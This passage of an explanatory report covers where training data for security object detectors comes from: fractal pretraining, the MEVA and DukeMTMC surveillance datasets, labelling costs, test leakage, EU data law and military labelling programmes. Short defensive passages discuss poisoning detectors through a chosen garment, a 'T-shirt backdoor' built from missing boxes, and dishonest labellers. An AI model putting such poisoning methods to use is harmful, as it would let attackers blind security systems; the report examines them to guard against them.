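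Self-training is another way to use unlabelled footage. The team trains a detector on its own labels, runs it on the unlabelled images, adds the boxes it finds as new labels and trains again. In experiments with COCO, *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* found that self-training still helped when the labelled dataset was large and pretraining no longer helped. Unlike Justad's method, self-training uses no outside model. But the first detector has to be fairly good, and its mistakes can carry over into the second.

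The team can document the provenance of its footage almost completely because it knows which camera recorded each frame and when. In principle, an attacker could still influence what the backbone learns by appearing in front of the cameras in a chosen garment for weeks. This attack would probably be weak because the attacker doesn't control the labels, and the team could reduce the risk by using footage from areas closed to the public.

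### Pretraining on computer-generated patterns

In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) pretrained a model without photographs. Their method, formula-driven supervised learning, uses patterns that a computer draws from mathematical rules. The patterns they used were fractals, shapes that repeat similar structures at different scales, as ferns and coastlines do.

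To draw one, the computer starts with a point (*x*, *y*) and moves it by a rule of this form:

(*x*, *y*) → (*ax* + *by* + *e*, *cx* + *dy* + *f*)

It has several such rules, each with its own values for *a* to *f*. It picks a rule at random, uses it to move the point, marks the new position, and repeats this many thousands of times until the marks form a picture. Each set of rules defines one class, and small random variations produce different images of that class, just as different photographs in a "dog" class show different dogs.

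The computer knows which rules it used, so every image comes with a correct label. In the notation of *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Formula-driven Supervised Learning* (2022), training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

*L*(φ_θ(*F*_y(*s*)), *y*)

Here *F*_y is the formula for class *y*, *s* is a random number that varies the image, φ_θ is the model, and *L* is the loss. The model has to learn about edges, curves and textures to tell thousands of these shapes apart. The generated images contain no people, so it has to learn what people look like entirely from the organisation's labelled images.

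Kataoka and colleagues found that pretraining on fractals beat pretraining on ImageNet or Places, a dataset of scenes, in some tests but not in others. A buyer therefore can't assume that choosing fractals lowers the score by a fixed amount, and would have to try both kinds of pretraining.

Researchers have since added contours, tilings and wave patterns. *FDSML* (October 2026) points out that most of these methods sort images into separate classes, even though a small change in a formula's numbers changes the shape only slightly. It instead trains the model to give similar features to images made from similar numbers.

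Synthetic images can also look more like real scenes. *Label-Free Synthetic Pretraining of Object Detectors* (2022) arranges 3D models of objects in computer-generated scenes. The detector is given a picture of one object and trained to find every copy of it in a scene, so it learns to locate objects as well as recognise them. The results were competitive with self-supervised pretraining on real images. The 3D models need no labels, but someone still has to make them, and if a team downloads them, its training scenes will lack whatever the makers left out.

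Fractal images have the clearest provenance of any pretraining data, because anyone with the same formulas, random numbers and software can reproduce them exactly. The team loses that advantage if it downloads weights pretrained on fractals, which Kataoka and colleagues also offer, because a publisher could have altered them like any other weights. To benefit fully, the team has to run the pretraining itself, and even then it depends on the software that draws the images and trains the model.

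Training from scratch removes even the patterns. The remaining doubts concern the training software and the people who labelled the images.

### A detector for CCTV cameras

*Towards large-scale, automated, accurate detection of CCTV camera objects using computer vision* (Turtiainen, Costin and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that finds surveillance cameras in street photographs. The team built it to map the cameras so that people could plan routes around them. COCO has no class for CCTV cameras, so the team had to label its own images.

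The team first labelled 3,401 images by hand, taken mainly from photo-sharing sites and Google Street View. Reviewers rejected the paper several times and considered the dataset too small. The team then expanded the dataset to 8,387 images with 10,419 labelled cameras. Collecting, labelling and checking all the data took at least five and a half person-months.

The team appears to have built this detector in-house. The paper lists the image sources and the version numbers of more than 20 software packages, but it does not name the detector's starting weights. There are only hints that they were pretrained. The team left most settings of one model at their default values, and the software normally loads an ImageNet backbone. The paper also mentions "transfer-training", which implies a pretrained model.

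The short training run is stronger evidence of pretraining. DetectoRS, one of the two final models, gave its best results after nine passes over the images. When He and colleagues trained a detector on 10,000 COCO images, it needed about 350 passes from random weights and about 100 from ImageNet weights. The CCTV task was easier, with only two kinds of object, but nine passes would be remarkably few for a large model starting from random weights. The team almost certainly used pretrained weights, but a reader can't tell which file they came from or who published it.

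Costin and co-authors report an accuracy of up to 98.7 per cent in the abstract of the version published in 2022. Turtiainen and colleagues call their old and new results "not entirely comparable", because they had switched to newer detectors, replaced the test images and changed the measure. The increase over the accuracy of the models trained on 3,401 images may therefore not be due to the extra labelling.

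They had also stopped counting cameras that covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, arguing that such small objects cause unnecessary false detections in street images. These made up 27 per cent of all cameras in the batch that volunteers labelled for the expansion. Leaving out the hardest quarter of the objects raises a score even if the detector hasn't improved.

The 98.7 per cent is an average precision at an overlap of 0.5, measured on the validation images, and does not directly measure the miss rate. DetectoRS did worse on the separate test images, and the team suspected slight overfitting. The paper reports that the other final model did best on the validation images after 19,999 training steps and on the test images after 24,999. Choosing the stopping point by the test score makes that score somewhat too high, because the test images are no longer fully held out.

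A small trial on a journalist's photographs comes closer to real use. The photographs showed 39 cameras, and two of the earlier models missed six each, or 15 per cent. Combining their results reduced the misses to four. The final models sometimes mistook round lamps for cameras, in one case with 99 per cent confidence.

The training experiments took at least 600 hours of GPU time in total. The team could have measured what the pretrained weights contributed by retraining one of the final models from random weights, for much longer, and testing both versions on the same images. It could also have measured the value of the extra labels by training that model on the original 3,401 images.

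## MEVA: a surveillance dataset filmed with consenting actors

The team that built a detector that finds CCTV cameras could collect its photographs from the web, but a team that needs surveillance footage of thefts or abandoned packages usually has to film it. MEVA (Multiview Extended Video with Activities) is a large public dataset made this way. The American company Kitware filmed it for Deep Intermodal Video Analytics (DIVA), a programme run by IARPA, the agency behind TrojAI.

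DIVA began in September 2017, according to *From Leaderboard to Operations* (2022). It aimed to produce software that could search hours of security video for the few relevant seconds. IARPA's web page for the programme, *DIVA*, gives the example of someone carrying a heavy object, loading it into a vehicle and driving away.

Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues (2020), in *MEVA*, describe the work from planning to release.

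| | |
|---|---|
| Site | Muscatatuck Urban Training Center, Indiana |
| Filming | About three weeks in total, in March and May |
| People | About 100 actors and 10 researchers |
| Ground cameras | 38, some of them thermal |
| Ground-camera video | 9,303 hours |
| Drone video | 42 hours |
| Labelled video by 2020 | 144 hours |
| Activity types | 37 |

### Planning the scenes

Kitware first listed seven scenarios of interest to people who work in public safety. One was a footrace, including registration, arrivals, the race and cleanup. The team then wrote 37 activities into these scenarios, most of them ordinary, such as opening a car boot, talking on a phone or making a U-turn. It classed only two, stealing an object and abandoning a package, as threats. It also scripted behaviour that software might confuse with the listed activities.

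A small trial shoot showed which activities would happen without a script. People open doors often, so the team could script fewer door openings, but it had to plan every theft to be sure of recording enough.

Actors who had detailed individual scripts concentrated on reaching the right place at the right time and stopped behaving naturally. Kitware therefore divided the actors into squads of five to eight, gave each squad leader a card with times and places, and let the leader decide who did what.

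Most scenes lasted between 15 minutes and an hour. The team could film four to eight short versions of a scene in a day, changing the crowd, vehicles or props each time. They filmed in both March and May, so the footage includes snow and extreme heat, with actors in winter jackets and T-shirts.

### Getting consent

An institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people, oversaw the project. Kitware sent the actors a consent document in advance and went through it with them at a briefing. The document covered how the team would film, what it would record, how others might use the footage and what the risks were. Kitware also showed the actors a sample of the licence it intended to use, CC-BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the material, even commercially, if they credit the source. The actors then discussed the project and asked questions in small groups. Filming began only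 after those who wanted to take part had signed.

MEVA was filmed at Muscatatuck, a training town with real roads and buildings. The Indiana National Guard runs the site and controls who enters, so few people who hadn't signed could walk into view. Corona and colleagues warn that missing consent can make a finished dataset unusable and waste everything spent on it.

### What staging changes

Staging lets a team film events that a real camera might record once in several years. The team can repeat a theft in different weather and from several angles, and labelling is easier because they know when each theft happened. Real security footage usually shows either the incident or the hours of normal activity around it, but not both. UCF-Crime, an older dataset, has real crimes but little or no background footage from the same scenes.

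However, actors staging a theft don't fear arrest. Kitware also showed the actors what each camera could see so that they could perform better, whereas a real thief might use that knowledge to stay out of view. The team partly made up for this by filming some periods without giving direction. During some of these periods, it staged thefts and other rare events to record how unprepared bystanders reacted.

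MEVA has over 9,000 hours of video but only about 100 actors, all filmed in one training town, so a model trained on it could easily learn the look of that town. The 2020 paper reports test results only on MEVA's own footage, so they don't measure how well the model would work at a railway station in another country.

The labelled tracks are also unevenly distributed across object types. People account for 90.7 per cent of them, bags for 0.15 per cent and bicycles for 0.05 per cent. An organisation that needs to detect abandoned luggage would have to film much more of it.

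### Students filmed without their consent

A team that doesn't ask for consent can film more people and capture their natural behavior. For DukeMTMC, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina set up eight cameras on campus in March 2014 and filmed about 2,000 students, mostly walking between lectures. The unstaged footage runs just over 14 hours and contains roughly 20 times as many people as MEVA.

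The Duke researchers put up posters with contact details for anyone who wanted their data deleted, according to *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) in The Chronicle, the student newspaper. The researcher who answered the newspaper's questions did not mention consent forms. Students could easily walk past a poster without reading it, and those who read it couldn't have known who would download the video years later.

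Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”*, traced who had used the dataset. He looked for research papers that cited it, checked whether the work would have required downloading it, and noted where the authors worked. More than 100 papers had used the dataset, and more than twice as many citations came from China as from the United States. The users included Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and two Chinese military universities. In 2018, researchers from SenseTime and SenseNets used the footage to improve software that follows one person from camera to camera. Both companies had supplied technology for monitoring Uighur Muslims.

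Harvey's method probably misses some users, since companies and armies don't publish everything they do. He also left out papers that only used a model pretrained on the dataset, because that doesn't require the images. A buyer of such a model could therefore depend on footage of Duke students without knowing it or appearing in his count.

Duke's researchers took the dataset down after Harvey and the *Financial Times* investigated it. In *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter in The Chronicle, one of the researchers apologised and explained that the aim had been to study how objects move in video, not to recognise faces. That may well have been the aim, but it did not affect how others used the downloaded data.

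Taking down the website also didn't remove existing copies. Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* reports that other researchers had copied the footage into new datasets, only some of which were later withdrawn. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or either of two other controversial datasets, and also identify derived datasets and models as a problem. A customer who asks a vendor to avoid DukeMTMC would have to name these derivatives too.

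Harvey lists IARPA among the funders of an earlier dataset whose subjects had not consented. Researchers photographed more than 1,700 students and staff at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs from an office window with an 800-millimetre lens.

MEVA's actors knew what they were agreeing to, but under the open licence Kitware has no more control over the footage than Duke had over its own. Any of the companies in Harvey's study could legally train on MEVA. An organisation that films its own staff or hired actors for one detector does not need to publish the footage, and it can promise the people filmed much narrower use.

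### Why Kitware labelled so little

Kitware had labelled about 1.5 per cent of its ground-camera footage by 2020. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, according to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023), so the full collection has about

9,303 × 3,600 × 30 ≈ 1 billion frames.

Drawing just one box in each frame, at ten seconds a box, would take 2.8 million hours, or more than 1,700 years for one person working 1,600 hours a year.

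Software can save much of this work because people move little between frames. Kitware's labellers marked where each person or object was at the start and end of an activity. The software filled in boxes along a straight line between those two positions, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk corrected them.

The need for accurate labels also limited how much video was labelled. NIST planned to use most of the labels to score other teams' software, and a wrong label would penalise a correct answer. NIST kept 122 of the 144 labelled hours secret for these tests, so the public initially got 22. Kitware has since added more, and AWS's *Multiview Extended Video with Activities (MEVA)* lists labels for about 184 hours.

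In the NIST tests, teams reported the share of activities their software missed and the share of time in which it reported an activity that wasn't happening. According to AFCEA's *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors*, DIVA came close to its goal of detecting 75 per cent of activities with a 2 per cent false alarm rate. If that rate is the share of time, each camera would produce about 29 minutes of false alarms a day.

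MEVA's labels are poorly suited to training a person detector. Kitware drew boxes around people only while they took part in one of 37 activities, which do not include walking, running or crawling. Someone who simply walks across a car park may have no box. A detector trained directly on these labels would learn to treat some of the people it should find as background. To avoid this, a team would first have to label everyone else in the frames it used.

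### Rules for labellers

The team needs written rules for doubtful cases before anyone draws a box. Kitware's rules define when each activity starts and ends and cover borderline cases at length. A person's box must include every visible limb with as little empty space as possible.

Kitware also told labellers to label what they could see in the pixels, not what they thought was happening. This makes labels more consistent, but it can be the wrong rule for a guarded site. The two Marines who approached DARPA's robot under a cardboard box would get no label if no part of them was visible, even though labellers watching the video would know they were there. A security team could instead add a class for objects that move when they shouldn't. The team also needs to decide how to label reflections, posters of people and somebody half hidden by a fence.

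Kitware tried using only Mechanical Turk workers and only its own experts. It settled on a mixture:

1. A trained outside team watches each five-minute clip and marks the activities.
2. Kitware's experts look for missed or wrong activities.
3. Mechanical Turk workers draw the boxes, and other workers judge them.
4. Experts fix the boxes on which the workers can't agree.

Fewer than 5 per cent of activities reached the last step. Over two months, training and regular feedback also helped the experts become three times as efficient at checking the outside team's work.

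An organisation using real camera footage may not be able to copy the third step, because doing so would show its staff and visitors to strangers around the world. If the footage is secret, the people who label it need security clearance.

### Checking whether labellers agree

Two labellers' boxes are usually compared with the same overlap measure used to score detectors. Suppose two people label someone who is 40 pixels wide, and their boxes are the same size but 4 pixels apart horizontally. The boxes share 36 of the 44 pixels of width they cover, an overlap of 0.82. For a distant person 10 pixels wide, the same 4-pixel difference gives 6/14, or 0.43. Detections are commonly required to reach 0.5, so one labeller's box would count as an error when scored against the other's. A low score on distant people may therefore partly reflect inconsistent labelling, which better training won't fix.

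Comparing labellers can also show how many people both of them missed. Suppose Anna finds 900 people in a set of frames, Ben finds 850, and 800 appear on both lists. If they worked independently, the estimated total is

900 × 850 / 800 ≈ 956.

Together they found 950, so about 6 are probably still unlabelled. Anna alone missed about 56, or 6 per cent. The estimate is likely too low because people who are far away or in shadow are hard for everyone to see.

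This calculation needs two people to label the same frames without seeing each other's work. Kitware tested that approach but chose to have one person label and another check, which let it cover more video. A smaller team could have two people label a few hundred frames independently to measure its error rate, then use one labeler and one checker for the rest.

Corona and colleagues report that labellers missed fewer than 0.6 per cent of activities, based on a review of cases where the contest software detected an activity with high confidence but there was no label. The figure excludes activities that both the labellers and the software missed, so the true share is probably higher.

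People found other mistakes only when they used the data for something new. *Temporally Consistent Dynamic Scene Graphs* (2024) reports that MEVA often gives one person several identity numbers within the same video. This hardly affects a detector, which treats each frame separately, but it made the labels unreliable for tracking, so the researchers had to relabel a subset.

Well-known datasets contain many errors too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, even though each picture needs only one class name. Detection labels can also be in the wrong place or missing, as many were in YOLOE-26's training data.

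Missing boxes in a test set make a detector look less accurate than it is. If 5 of 100 people have no box, a detector that finds all 100 will appear to have raised 5 false alarms.

### Keeping near-copies out of the test

Once the labels are ready, the team has to decide which images to keep for testing. With video, choosing frames at random is a mistake. If 80 per cent of frames go into training, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of test frames have a nearly identical frame in the training set, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. A detector could then score well by memorising the scene, a problem known as data leakage.

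Splitting by camera isn't enough if several cameras film the same place. MEVA's cameras are synchronised and some of their views overlap, so the same man in the same red coat could appear in training from one side and in the test from the other. Splitting only by day leaves every background familiar. The safest test uses cameras and days that are both absent from training. If the team sets aside a fifth of each, the footage divides like this:

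| | Training days | Held-out days |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras | 64%: training | 16%: tests new days |
| Held-out cameras | 16%: tests new cameras | 4%: tests both |

This leaves less footage for training, but testing on three groups helps explain why a detector fails. If it does well on new days but badly on new cameras, it has probably learned the backgrounds. A site that will keep using the same cameras can rely mainly on the results for new days, provided those days include other seasons. A vendor that sells to other sites needs the results in the bottom row.

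The test videos in the relabelled MEVA subset come from 12 cameras, 3 of which do not appear in the training videos. A model's average score over all 12 would therefore be a weak guide to its performance at a new location.

Even a split by camera and day puts the same 100 actors in both the training and test sets. Kitware photographed the actors each day and gave them numbered GPS loggers, so a user could in principle hold some actors out. But the actors often appear in groups, and a frame that shows both a held-out actor and a training actor can't go in either set.

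### A labelling budget

Take a team that wants 50,000 labelled frames with six boxes in each. At ten seconds a box, drawing them takes

50,000 × 6 × 10 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds, or about 830 hours.

Checking adds a good deal. The other rates in this table are also assumptions:

| Task | Time allowed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 300,000 boxes | 10 seconds each | 833 |
| Check every box | 3 seconds each | 250 |
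| Search every frame for missing objects | 10 seconds each | 139 |
| Redraw a tenth of the boxes | 10 seconds each | 83 |
| Total | | about 1,300 |

That is roughly ten months' work for one person, and ten seconds a box is fairly optimistic. In *Extreme Clicking for Efficient Object Annotation* (2017), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues cut the time to 7 seconds by having labellers click an object's top, bottom, left and right edges. They reported that the traditional method takes about five times as long. At 35 seconds a box, the drawing alone would take about 2,900 hours.

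Whole projects take even longer per object. Labelling COCO's 2.5 million objects took 70,000 hours, or about 100 seconds each, although workers also traced the objects' outlines. The CCTV-camera dataset took five and a half person-months, or nearly five minutes per labelled camera, including the search for photographs.

The choice of frames to label matters as much as their number. At 30 frames a second, one camera records 50,000 frames in 28 minutes. Taking one frame every ten minutes from each of 38 cameras would spread the same number of frames over nine days.

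Filming can easily cost more than labelling. If MEVA's 100 actors worked eight hours a day, five days a week for three weeks, that would be about 12,000 hours, nine times the labelling budget above. A site that needs footage of only a few approaches to one fence could manage with a dozen people for several days, though the footage would have less variety with so few people.

### European law on filming people

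In the European Union, video in which someone can be identified is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an organisation that records people to train a detector. The organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It must tell people what it is doing and keep no more footage than it needs. Large-scale monitoring of a public place also requires a written assessment of the risks to the people filmed.

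Consent works better with hired actors than with employees, who may feel unable to refuse their employer. A poster like Duke's can inform people, but walking past it is not consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear positive act. People can also withdraw consent at any time. An organisation could then delete footage it had kept private, but could not recall copies of footage it had published under an open licence.

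Training a model is a different purpose from security, so an organisation that wants to train on its existing security camera recordings has to show that the two purposes are compatible or find a separate legal ground. These recordings are attractive because they show the real site and cost nothing to film.

These rules may change because the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) was still a compromise text in June 2026.

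### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules on training-data quality for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to have data-management practices that cover where the data came from, the original purpose of any personal data, and how people labelled and cleaned it. Developers must also look for biases and for gaps that would prevent them from complying. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and it must take account of the place and circumstances in which the system will operate.

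MEVA's records would cover origin and labelling well, but the dataset on its own would be weak evidence that a detector suits a European border crossing, because all the footage comes from one town in Indiana. Article 10 allows a developer to meet the requirements by combining datasets, so adding footage from the crossing itself could address this weakness.

Representative data may not protect well against intruders. If one visitor in 10,000 crawls, a representative dataset has almost no crawling in it. A developer could argue that a system meant to catch intruders needs more examples of crawling, but the article doesn't specify how many. Official technical standards might have helped, but they are late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

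The rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amending law's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining on new images. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

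### Which detectors count as high-risk

Many security detectors probably fall outside Article 10. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that software searching for weapons or particular clothes, without using biometric data, is not high-risk under the remote biometric identification category. They say the same of a system that spots suspicious objects in a station or airport. A gun detector in a school corridor is also unlikely to fall under the education category, because that category's rule on students' behaviour concerns cheating in tests.

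Other categories could still apply. One covers detecting people in border control, so a person detector at a border would probably be high-risk. A detector that protects a power station or waterworks might count as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exempt a European version of Squad X.

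Under the draft guidelines, having a guard review every alert does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The draft also treats a person detector and a face-recognition program as one system if the detector passes its boxes to the program and the program identifies people at a distance. The guidelines had not been finalised by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500, so both points could change.

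### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

The duty to meet Article 10 falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. For a high-risk detector, this usually means:

| What the organisation does | Who must meet Article 10 |
|---|---|
| Uses a vendor's high-risk detector unchanged | The vendor |
| Fine-tunes it in a way the vendor planned for and assessed | The vendor |
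| Changes it substantially in a way the vendor did not assess | The organisation |
| Adapts an ordinary detector for a high-risk use | The organisation |
| Builds a detector on a downloaded backbone | The organisation |

An organisation that becomes the provider needs information that only the original developer may have. Under the amended law, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company that supplies a model as a component must agree in writing what information and help it will give. Legal 500 reports that breaking these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

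The written-agreement rule does not apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An organisation that fine-tunes a free detector for a border crossing may therefore be responsible for data that the publisher has no duty to describe. It is also unclear whether Article 10 covers the images used to pretrain a downloaded backbone, since it refers to training data without mentioning them. A cautious organisation would choose a model with published datasets, such as YOLO26, and save a copy of the publisher's description of them in case the page changes.

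## Government-built datasets: NGA's Sequoia contract and Ukraine's Avengers Labs

Kitware could show MEVA's footage to online workers because the actors had agreed to its publication. An intelligence agency can't show them secret satellite images, so it needs labellers it trusts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, may spend up to $708 million on labelling under a contract called Sequoia. Ukraine's defence ministry also doesn't want to hand over its battlefield footage, which foreign companies want to use to train models.

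### What the Sequoia contract buys

NGA (2024) asked for bids in September 2024 on a contract that would give one company up to seven years of work. The contract supports Maven, a programme that uses computer vision to find and follow objects in images from satellites, aircraft and other sensors. The contract also covers language processing and office automation, so not all of the money is for labelling images.

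In September 2025 NGA chose Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company in Virginia, for its Sequoia data-labelling contract. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* reports that Sequoia runs for three years, with an option for four more. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that NGA officials call it the US government's largest AI labelling project so far.

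NGA may spend much less than the $708 million ceiling, which averages about $101 million a year. Drawing boxes is probably a small part of the cost. At $22 an hour and 35 seconds a box, each box costs about 21 cents in wages, so $101 million would pay for some 470 million boxes a year. The real number must be far lower, because the money also has to cover checking, software, secure buildings and the work of partner companies.

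Outsiders can't judge whether NGA is getting good value. The full request for bids is on a classified website. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is also classified, and so is its only recommendation, which remains open.

### Who may label the images

Early in Maven, the Pentagon hired Google to help build software that recognised objects in drone video. In October 2017, Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that divided work into small tasks for people who signed up online. The Intercept (2019) reported this from emails it had obtained. An account executive at CrowdFlower, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military.

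Hiding the client gave some protection, since a worker who doesn't know what an image is for has little reason to mislabel it on purpose. But a worker who recognised the images could have copied them or learned which objects the Pentagon wanted its software to find.

Enabled Intelligence recruits very differently. The conditions below come from its job advert, *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, and the pay comes from another version of the same advert.

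| | Crowd workers in 2017 | Enabled Intelligence's labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People who sign up online | US citizens eligible for a Top Secret/SCI clearance |
| Where they work | Anywhere; the platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the US | The company's office in Falls Church, Virginia |
| Pay | As little as $1 an hour on such sites | $20 to $24, presumably per hour |

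The Intercept does not report where the people who labelled Maven's images lived or what they earned. The left-hand column therefore describes the industry and the platform, not necessarily that job, and it isn't evidence that anyone in Russia saw the images.

Over a 1,300-hour project, the difference in wages would be about $27,000, which a defence agency could easily afford. Finding enough people who can get a clearance is probably harder. Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI in Major Defense Contract* reports that Enabled Intelligence doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. About 60 per cent of its staff are neurodivergent, and some new employees came through Melwood, a charity that trains people with disabilities. Hamilton (2024) reports that graduates of a labelling course run with Melwood could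 also obtain the clearance.

Screening lowers the risk of leaks and sabotage, but a cleared labeller can still mistake one aircraft for another. Melwood (2025) says the company's teams are more than 95 per cent accurate but doesn't explain how that was measured. If the figure is right, up to 1 label in 20 could be wrong. The T-shirt backdoor needed missing boxes in only about 3 per cent of the training images, so tampering on that scale could pass for ordinary mistakes.

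### Five million frames from the war in Ukraine

Avengers Labs is a platform where Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies train models on more than 5 million labelled frames. Most of the frames come from drones through DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. The British government's press release *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) says that thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors collect the data. The labelled objects include tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones.

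The dataset has about three times as many images as Objects365, the larger of YOLO26's two training sets, but it must contain far fewer separate scenes. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying in March 2026 that the images came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If 50,000 flights supplied all 5 million frames, that is an average of 100 per flight, and many of those would show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle.

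Drawing one box in every frame at 35 seconds a box would take about 49,000 hours, or $1.1 million in wages at Enabled Intelligence's rates. The footage is much harder to replace than the boxes. The ministry says private companies couldn't collect a dataset of this size and quality, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. The ministry is very probably right, although it has an interest in promoting its platform.

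The ministry also says software trained on the dataset analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Interfax-Ukraine's report of the statement includes no false-alarm rate or test method.

The share of all targets that the software finds is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the targets that everyone missed. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the video. Analysts find 800 of them, and the software finds 560 of those 800, or 70 per cent of the analysts' list. If the software also finds 40 of the 200 vehicles that the analysts missed, it has found 600 of the 1,000, and the true figure is 60 per cent.

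More than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the Avengers Labs platform by September 2026, and soldiers were using three of the resulting products, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). This suggests that developers find the data useful, though it doesn't show how accurate their models are.

### Training on images a company can't see

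Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership in August 2026 that gives British companies access to Avengers Labs. The British defence ministry will select up to 12 companies, which must then pass Ukraine's export-control checks. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had never let a foreign country use the platform itself, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Denmark joined in November. Its developers will also work without direct access to the dataset, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

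The announcements don't describe the technical arrangements, but training in a protected environment generally works like this:

1. The company sends its model and training code to the platform.
2. The platform runs the code on the labelled frames, using computers that the data's owner controls.
3. The company receives the trained weights and test scores, but no images.

This protects Ukraine, because raw frames could reveal where its drones fly and what their cameras can make out. It also means that the companies can check some things for themselves but not others:

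| Question | How a company could find out |
|---|---|
| How many frames show snow or darkness? | Ask the ministry for counts |
| How many vehicles have no box? | Ask the ministry, or an inspector with access |
| Does the model work on other footage? | Test it on the company's own images |
| Do the weights show signs of a backdoor? | Scan them, if the company may take them away |

A British company therefore chooses the model and the training method but has to trust the ministry about what the images show. Deliberate poisoning by Ukraine seems very unlikely, since the ministry trains its own detection software on the dataset and has a strong reason to keep it clean. Labelling mistakes and coverage gaps are more realistic concerns, and the company's engineers can't find them by looking through the pictures.

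Anonymisation could make even the test scores harder to interpret. The ministry removes identifying information from the data, but the announcements don't specify which information. If it removes the time and place of each frame, a company can't confirm that its test frames come from different flights than its training frames. Any near-copies shared between the two sets would raise the score.

An independent inspector could solve part of the problem. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a red team, which tries to make a system fail, or a certification body to test models before critical use. An inspector with security clearance could also examine the training data on behalf of all 12 companies. If the inspector checked 3,000 frames at random and found no missing boxes, they could use the rule of three to estimate that less than about 0.1 per cent of all frames have missing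 boxes. The inspector would have to choose the frames, because the ministry could leave out the worst ones.

A company may also need entirely different images. The first British pilot under the partnership will use buried fibre-optic cables to protect a defence site from protesters and spies. According to the press release, the project uses Ukrainian data, but the release doesn't specify which data. Aerial images of tanks would do little to help a model detect a person at a fence in England.

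### Museum bombers as stand-ins

Ukrainian developers reportedly used a Tu-95MS, a Tu-160 and a Tu-22M3 at a museum in Poltava to train recognition software before drones attacked Russian airbases in June 2025. Russia has the same Soviet bomber models but keeps them on guarded airfields.

The evidence for the museum story is thin. In *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How*, Litnarovych attributes it to one outlet, Clash Report, and quotes no official or developer who confirms it. Litnarovych writes that the developers studied the aircraft but gives no number of images and no test results. It is a reasonable guess that they photographed the aircraft. The article says only that the work "appears to be tied" to the attacks, which doesn't establish that the training helped.

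Photographing museum aircraft makes sense because a photographer can record an aircraft's shape from every side, in any weather, at almost no cost. But 1,000 photographs of one Tu-160 still show only one aircraft. A model trained on them may learn the museum's grass and fences along with the wings, and it won't learn what the plane looks like with tyres on top.

A team can reduce the first problem by pasting the aircraft onto pictures of runways, and can paste on tyres too. It needs a test set of real targets to find out whether this worked. Even 30 satellite or drone images of bombers on Russian airfields would be more informative than several thousand held-out museum photographs.

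### Insiders and contractors

An organisation that owns its images still has to trust the people who handle them. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, has reported on a Defense Department employee who was sentenced to prison after printing hundreds of classified documents. The case shows that a government job doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, but it was a leak, and a publicly documented case of an insider altering the labels in a military dataset is much harder to find.

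The damage a dishonest labeller could do depends on how the organisation distributes the work. Suppose 200 people receive images at random, and one of them leaves every vehicle with a certain marking unlabelled. That person sees about 0.5 per cent of those vehicles. The others label the rest, so the detector still learns to find them. But if one person handles every image of a rare aircraft, no other labeller's work makes up for the missing labels.

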